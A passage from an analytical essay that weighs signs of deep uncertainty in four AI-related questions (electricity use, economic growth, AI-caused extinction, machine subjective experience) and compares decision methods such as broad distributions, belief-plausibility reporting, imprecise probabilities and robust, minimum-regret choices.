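A near-term test fails for the same reason. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but no capability on the survey's list got that answer from a majority of researchers. Many members of the public would therefore see an excellent AI therapist as strong evidence of subjective experience, while many researchers would see it as weak evidence, which could push their views apart. Even in 2101, when people will know whether AI has caused extinction, they may still be arguing about whether the machines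 of 2026 felt anything.

### The four questions side by side

| Sign | (a) Data-centre electricity, 2030 | (b) US growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | (c) Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | (d) Subjective experience in an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, lasting disagreement | **Absent.** Projections and past trends are close together | **Partial.** Group medians run from 3.5% to 5.3%, but much of the spread is each forecaster's own doubt | **Present.** Two groups' odds stayed about 200 times apart after eight weeks of debate | **Present.** Answers are more scattered than random picks, and the philosophical dispute is old |
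| Contradictory models | **Weak.** Demand trends conflict, but supply limits the total until 2030 | **Present.** Growth fades or explodes depending on the last human tasks | **Unclear.** Nobody has credible models to compare | **Present.** Theories give opposite answers about the same machine |
| Answers that shift with wording | **Absent.** Anyone can correct a slip in units | **Untested.** People may picture different machines under "rapid" | **Present for the public.** A median of 2% became 1 in 30 million; nobody has tested experts | **Weak.** The two formats agree, apart from the missing "never" |
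| No comparable past cases | **Absent.** Several years of growth give a narrow range | **Partial.** Earlier machines are a guide, but none did most human work | **Present.** Candidate classes give anything from under 1 in 200,000 to over one half | **Present.** Nobody knows which systems to count |
| No near-term test | **Absent.** Each year's total is a test | **Partial.** Researchers can measure the pace of automation but not its final extent | **Present.** The best question would narrow the gap by about 5% | **Present.** People disagree about what any result would mean |

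### Signs that share a cause

Several of the entries marked "present" may have the same cause, so counting them may be misleading. When a question has no past cases, modellers have no data to fit their equations to, experts have no record to correct their guesses against, and survey respondents have no known figure to convert from one format to another.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how large the error can be. Each row counts only questions that already have the signs in the rows above it.

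| Sign | Share of deeply uncertain questions | Share of other questions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Wide disagreement | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Answers that shift with wording | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 5.4, which moves someone from even odds to 84%. If each of the three signs had a ratio of 4 when taken alone, an analyst who ignored the overlap would multiply them to get 64 and end up above 98%. The practical rule is to ask how often each new sign would appear on an ordinary question that already had the others.

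A sign is therefore most informative when the other signs gave no reason to expect it. Economists have a century of national accounts, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why versions of the same growth model fit the past and then diverge. That conflict is stronger evidence of deep uncertainty than an equally sharp one on a subject with no data. It is stronger still if no test that could choose between the models is due, because such a test would end the conflict.

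Lasting disagreement among experts is a stronger sign of deep uncertainty when their answers also hold steady under rewording. If each expert gives the same figure however the question is put, and the figures still differ, their views really conflict. If the figures change with the wording, some of the apparent disagreement is noise, though the experts may then have no settled probability. A lack of past cases is a stronger sign when there is also no accepted theory, since either past cases or a theory could have supported an estimate.

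An answer that shifts with the question's wording is the weakest sign by itself. Students in Tversky and Koehler's study gave inconsistent answers about causes of death, even though statisticians can look up the figures. The lack of a near-term test is nearly as weak alone, since a fair lottery fifty years away, as in the earlier example, has known odds. Contradictory models that remain plausible after a fair comparison are probably the strongest single sign, because they show directly that nobody knows the right structure.

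For subjective experience, the number of signs present matters less than their cause. The four signs marked "present" come largely from one fact, that there is no test for it, so they are close to a single piece of evidence. But that fact is nearly decisive, because without a test specialists can't establish which model is right, and this meets the first clause of the definition of deep uncertainty.

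### When experts agree and are wrong

The signs can also fail in the opposite direction. Experts may agree, past data may look adequate, and a test may be due soon, yet everybody may still be wrong. Recent AI forecasts provide several possible examples. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

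| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Sign visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | None |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (medians of three groups) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 | None |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Two plausible trends |
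| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | Wide disagreement |

The signs did give a warning on the open mathematics problem. In 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions set in 2000. Another quarter gave 30% or less, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about ten or more. That spread was a reason not to rely on a single date.

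FrontierMath is a subtler case. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. He also read the scores on the wrong scale. If a rise from 2% to 4% is treated as a doubling, the next four scores are 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. If it is treated as a gain of two points, they are 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. Both rules fit the first two scores exactly, but after four more steps one answer is more than five times the other. This is a small example of contradictory models, which an analyst would have seen by running both rules but could not see from a median forecast of 32%.

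The revenue question shows few, if any, of the five signs. Forecasters had past sales figures to go on, the forecast would resolve within about a year and a half, and the quantity was clear. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd, by contrast, had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high. The range of individual forecasts was a better guide than the median.

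The Forecasting Research Institute found that its three groups agreed closely on task length, but they could still all be wrong, because they could watch the same trend and all misjudge its acceleration.

Checking the direction of earlier errors might also have helped. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be too high about as often as too low. By mid-2025, results from the 2022 tournament showed that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. Repeated revisions in one direction are a similar warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, and leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or had kept an old habit of placing the goal 15 to 25 years away.

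This check needs care because one burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts too low, and together those misses are little more evidence than a single miss. It is also easy to overcorrect and forecast progress that is too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

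A forecast can be wrong even when the question isn't deeply uncertain. Todd could name his two mistakes, corrected both by the end of 2025, and reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If forecasters can find an error, agree on it and do better next time, they could probably have defended a probability for the question. Revenue in 2026 was that kind of question, and the superforecasters got it wrong. One side of the extinction dispute will also turn out to have been closer, but this won't show that it knew the probability in 2026.

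A harder case to catch is an assumption that the experts all share and that no available evidence could test. None of the five signs can detect such an assumption directly. An analyst can at best ask the experts what they all take for granted, then work out how much the answer would change if that assumption were false.

### Verdicts

Electricity use in 2030 is not deeply uncertain. This verdict is firm, but it does not extend to 2035. An analyst can defend a probability distribution centred near 1,000 TWh, with a lower tail wide enough to allow for a collapse in investment. The projections' main shared assumption is that shortages will hold back construction for the next few years. If the shortages eased sooner, electricity use could be well above the projections, but that would be an ordinary forecasting error.

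Whether an AI system has subjective experience is deeply uncertain, and this is the firmest of the four verdicts. The verdict applies only to advanced systems, since hardly anyone is unsure about simple devices such as pocket calculators. The question also meets the clause about values: in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. The median respondent in both groups gave a 60% chance that we would be able to tell if such a system existed. The verdict would have to change if specialists accepted a test for subjective experience, but the survey gives no reason to expect one soon.

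Whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 is also deeply uncertain. This verdict is firm, but counting the signs would exaggerate the evidence for it, because the lack of past cases probably explains much of the disagreement and the public's unstable answers. People might still have found a good near-term test without past cases, but the search described by Rosenberg and colleagues did not find one strong enough. The evidence on wording is the weakest, because nobody has repeated the 1-in-X experiment with experts.

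Of the four questions, American growth around 2050 under rapid AI progress is the hardest to classify. It is probably deeply uncertain, with moderate confidence. This verdict rests on the models, because the survey groups' medians differ by less than two percentage points, which would not justify it alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the assumption about the last human tasks matters before 2060 only if machines improve quickly, and rapid AI progress makes that more likely. Output and employment show no large effect of AI yet, but this doesn't help to choose between the views, because Todd and most other forecasters expected it, including many who foresaw fast progress. In the pilot survey by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters who assumed a threefold acceleration of AI progress still disagreed widely about its social effects. This verdict is the most likely of the four to change if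 several years of data show machines taking over nearly every task, or making no further progress on the last few.

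## Whether a positive result rules out using a probability

The questions about extinction, machine experience and growth under rapid AI progress were all judged deeply uncertain, or probably so, but governments and companies still have to make decisions that depend on them. They can still use a probability, but no single figure has enough support to settle an argument. People disagree about what to use instead, and how much this matters depends on the decision.

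### Two decisions

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if an AI catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the measure saves 100*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1%. Suppose also that the evidence leaves any probability from 0.1% to 20% defensible. These are roughly the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The 1% threshold falls inside this probability range, with the measure saving 0.1 on average at the bottom and 20 at the top. Anyone who treats either end as a settled figure will confidently reject or adopt the measure, so it matters whether the evidence supports that confidence.

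If the measure costs only 0.05, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.05%, which is below the whole range. If it costs 25, it is worth taking only above 25%, which is above the whole range. In both cases the choice is the same whether or not the question is deeply uncertain, so nobody needs to establish that or resolve the disagreement between the two camps. An analyst should therefore divide the cost by the loss prevented, and check whether the result falls inside the range, before spending much effort on the five signs.

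The ends of the range need defending too. If every participant's final figure counted as defensible, the range would run from 0.0001% to 55%, and all three thresholds would fall inside it.

### A broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement about when AI will transform the world by spreading their own probabilities widely over the possible dates. Someone with a narrow forecast assumes it is very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, but Ord thinks they do about half the time. The experts' own forecasts are also wider than their headline dates suggest. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI early, thought AI was most likely to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance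 of this happening by then, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from 2027 to after 2050.

A distribution this wide can still guide a plan. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so the risk that the book will come too late lowers its expected value by only about a fifth. Kokotajlo's distribution gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next and 37% to all later ones, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability. Ord also warns that a minister may misuse uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but a blunt response.

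For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, a spread of probabilities reduces to a single average. Someone who gives the two camps equal weight gets about 10% and would buy the measure that costs 1. Even a 5% weight on the concerned camp puts the average above the 1% threshold. This is a strong argument for buying the measure, because few outsiders could justify being more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right. Taking the geometric mean of the two camps' odds, as in the first section, gives about 1.6%. Either figure justifies a measure that costs 1, but only the 10% figure justifies one that costs 5.

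### One chance in *n*

A reader of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an introduction to simulation methods for policy researchers, objected that people can always assign probabilities. Someone who cannot rank *n* outcomes by likelihood can give each a probability of 1/*n* and calculate the average result. In the reader's example, an action might gain 1,000, gain 500 or lose 500, and doing nothing yields zero. If each outcome has a one-third chance, the action is worth about 333 on average, so doing nothing would seem foolish.

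The result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. If the loss could come about in four ways, and each counts as a separate outcome, there are six outcomes and the average is −83. Doing nothing now looks better, even though nobody has learned anything new. For extinction caused by AI, listing only extinction and survival gives extinction a probability of 50%. Dividing survival into nine kinds of future lowers that to 10%, and dividing it into 199 kinds lowers it to 0.5%, which is below the threshold for the measure that costs 1.

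Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose we know only that some measure of AI progress doubles every 1 to 10 years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the true time is below 5.5 years. But the same range is also 0.1 to 1 doublings a year, and if every rate is equally likely, that chance is 91%.

Equal probabilities also describe conflicting evidence badly. Someone who has several strong reasons on each side of a question, and cannot weigh them against each other, might settle on 50%. If that expressed an exact balance, one more weak reason should make one side more likely. But most people in that position would still be unable to say which side was more likely.

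The objection does refute the stronger claim that nobody can calculate an expected value under deep uncertainty, because an analyst can always assign each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n*. Doing so is harmless if every reasonable way of dividing the outcomes leads to the same decision, but misleading otherwise.

### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends asking experts for more than a probability. Imagine a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank sides, while the other three sides are hidden. Lohn describes this knowledge with three numbers that add up to 1:

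- *C*, the weight of evidence that the event will happen (here 1/6);
- *N*, the weight of evidence that it will not (2/6);
- *I*, ignorance (3/6).

In this scheme, *C* is the "belief" in a star, and *C* + *I*, or 4/6, is its "plausibility", which is 1 minus the evidence against a star.

An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, the expert claims to have no ignorance and thinks the evidence mostly points away from catastrophe. In the second, the expert has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker would want to know which the expert means, and it would help to ask Lohn's two extra questions, which are how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

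Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*). The table shows the results for Lohn's hypothetical versions of the sceptical and concerned groups. It also includes a second conversion, which divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | *C*/(*C* + *N*) | *C* + *I*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
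| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two groups have equal evidence for catastrophe, yet under Lohn's formula their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. Lohn concludes that such groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. But the gap is this large because the formula leaves out *I*, which in effect divides ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence. Dividing ignorance equally, as the 1/*n* rule would, reduces the gap to a factor of two. Lohn's footnote likens ignorance to a prior probability of 0.5, which fits equal division better than it fits the formula.

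Neither conversion works well when ignorance is large. Under equal division, someone with no evidence would put extinction at 50%. Under Lohn's formula, the concerned group's 25% depends on 0.2% of the total weight, and moving *C* from 0.0005 to 0.0015 would double it to 50%. Leaving the three numbers unconverted is better. Nobody has asked the real participants for their three numbers, but based on their written reasons, Lohn expects that they also differed over the evidence for catastrophe.

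Combining several experts raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 where both support catastrophe and 0.68 where both support no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The table also shows the results if the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or if the analyst counts each expert as only 30% reliable.

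| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster: belief and plausibility | Yager: belief and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The choice of rule matters a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the others. What the experts meant matters more, because belief is about ten times as high in the second row as in the first. This is a reason to ask Lohn's questions even if nobody trusts the arithmetic that follows.

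Dempster's rule can give strange results. Applied to experts at 0.1% and 20% who admit no ignorance, it gives 0.025%, which is lower than either expert's figure and too low to justify even the measure that costs 0.05. This happens because the rule treats the experts as independent and counts both figures as evidence against catastrophe. For experts who are not independent, such as those who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average and gives about 1.6% here. Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules whose results vary so much, and that experts' answers to the new questions would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

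### Whether a rational person needs a single number

Lohn's proposal assumes that people can reasonably hold something less exact than a probability. Decision theorists have argued about this since the 1950s, when the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had a probability for every event. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices in which many reasonable people break those axioms and do not want to obey them.

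In one of Ellsberg's examples, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. When a red ball would win $100, most of the people he asked preferred to draw from the first urn. When a black ball would win, they still preferred the first. No probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices, because it would have to be below 50% for the first choice and above 50% for the second. Some people reconsidered when they saw the conflict, but others, including Savage, kept to their choices.

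Ellsberg found that in such situations many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. This could change a decision about AI. Someone whose best estimate of the catastrophe's probability is 0.5% would refuse to pay 1 for the safety measure if they used only that estimate, but would pay if they also gave a weight of 3% to the worst figure in the range, 20%.

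Such choices may be common without being rational. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even where a range seems reasonable. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it seems reasonable to say that the chance of more toothpaste next is somewhere between 10% and 80%.

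The argument uses two bets on an event such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a single probability for rain will always want at least one of the bets, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But someone with a range of 10% to 80% could refuse A because rain may be 80% likely, and then refuse B because it may be only 10% likely.

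Elga considers several rules that would prevent this:

- **Bet according to the middle of the range**, here 45%. This works, but the person then behaves as if they had an exact probability, so the range no longer serves a purpose.
- **Narrow the range after each choice**, so that anyone who refuses A must now think rain at least 60% likely. But refusing a bet provides no evidence about the weather.
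- **Judge the two choices as a sequence, or make a plan and keep to it.** The person may then refuse B when it comes alone but not after refusing A, although B offers the same money in both cases.

Other philosophers reject Elga's conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also disputes Elga's case. The dispute matters outside philosophy because a wide enough range of probabilities can seem to make every action optional. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2026) uses Elga's view to argue against the claim that impartial altruists can never justify preferring one action to another.

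A government could make the mistake Elga describes. Suppose it can buy the measure that costs 1 and can also relax a regulation, which gains 2. If the catastrophe happens, the measure prevents a loss of 100 and relaxing the regulation adds a loss of 100, so doing both yields a certain gain of 1. An office that judged the proposals separately might reject the first because the risk may be only 0.1% and the second because it may be 20%. Reviewing them together would prevent this without requiring a single probability. For institutions, Elga's argument is mainly a reason to avoid judging related proposals separately.

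Elga's conclusion would not resolve deep uncertainty even if it were correct. He notes that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities. One perfectly rational person could therefore assign 0.1% and another 20%, and they would have no agreed figure to give a government.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in public policy, whatever an individual may reasonably believe. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages everyone who would benefit from them. It owes those people an explanation, which it cannot give if the forecaster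 could not explain the forecast.

They also worry about multiplying a poorly supported probability by an enormous loss. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe would seem to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development. For people who also value all possible future lives, almost any probability above zero could make preventing extinction the top priority. In the decision test, the threshold falls as the estimated loss rises. If the measure that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.001%. A dispute about values can therefore determine whether the measure is justified before anyone discusses the probability.

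Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". This is stricter than requiring a measure to be worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%. If the risk is negligible, the measure that costs 0.05 prevents almost no loss, so it would need other benefits worth at least 0.05. Public reporting of AI incidents might meet this condition because it would also help people find ordinary faults.

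A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader also thought governments should check that a policy is helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for laws that forbid things, but it applies less strongly to public spending on research or emergency planning, and it doesn't make inaction safe.

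### Actions that do acceptably across the range

Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty prefer to test options against many possible futures. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* argues that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that governments should not base their policies on one forecast of AI progress to 2030 and should revise them regularly.

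The next table adds a partial measure that costs 0.1 and prevents 60 of the 100 units of loss. Each entry is the option's cost plus the average remaining loss. An option's regret is its entry minus the lowest entry at the same probability.

| Option | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 20% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Partial measure | 0.14 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
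| Full measure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The full measure has the smallest maximum regret, and it is the only option that never costs more than 2. Neither finding requires probabilities for the columns. But the result depends heavily on the top of the range. If the range ended at 1.5%, the partial measure would be the best choice, with a maximum regret of 0.04. The result also depends on what counts as "acceptable", because the partial measure would pass a limit of 10.

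Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two related challenges to the advice to seek options that are good enough across many futures. First, the advice may seem sensible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities, perhaps when choosing which futures to test. Second, its defenders need to explain why people should accept a good enough option instead of looking for the best one while taking robustness into account.

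Planners can rely less on the top of the range by starting with the partial measure and deciding in advance what evidence would make them adopt the full one. This works well if a warning is likely to come in time. The adversarial collaboration found no strong test for extinction this decade, so being able to adopt the full measure later is a weaker reason to hold back in that case.

### What each position would do

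None of these writers discusses the two measures, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The table assumes that the only alternative to each measure is to do nothing.

| Position | Measure costs 1 (pays above 1%) | Measure costs 0.05 (pays above 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad distribution (Ord) | Buy it, unless the sceptics deserve more than about 95% of the weight | Buy it |
| Three-part report (Lohn) | Report a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 20%, and let the decision-maker choose how to weigh them | Buy it, since it pays at both figures |
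| Public justification (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Don't impose it on the strength of any figure in the range | Adopt it if its other benefits cover the cost |
| Robust action (RAND) | Buy it, since the greatest regret is 0.9 with it and 19 without it | Buy it |

The positions differ on who should bear the burden of proof for the expensive measure, and further study of the five signs would not settle that. They differ much less on the cheap measure. But a measure can look cheaper than it is if it rarely works. If the one that costs 0.05 works only one time in ten, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 0.5%, rather than 0.05%, which puts its threshold back inside the range.
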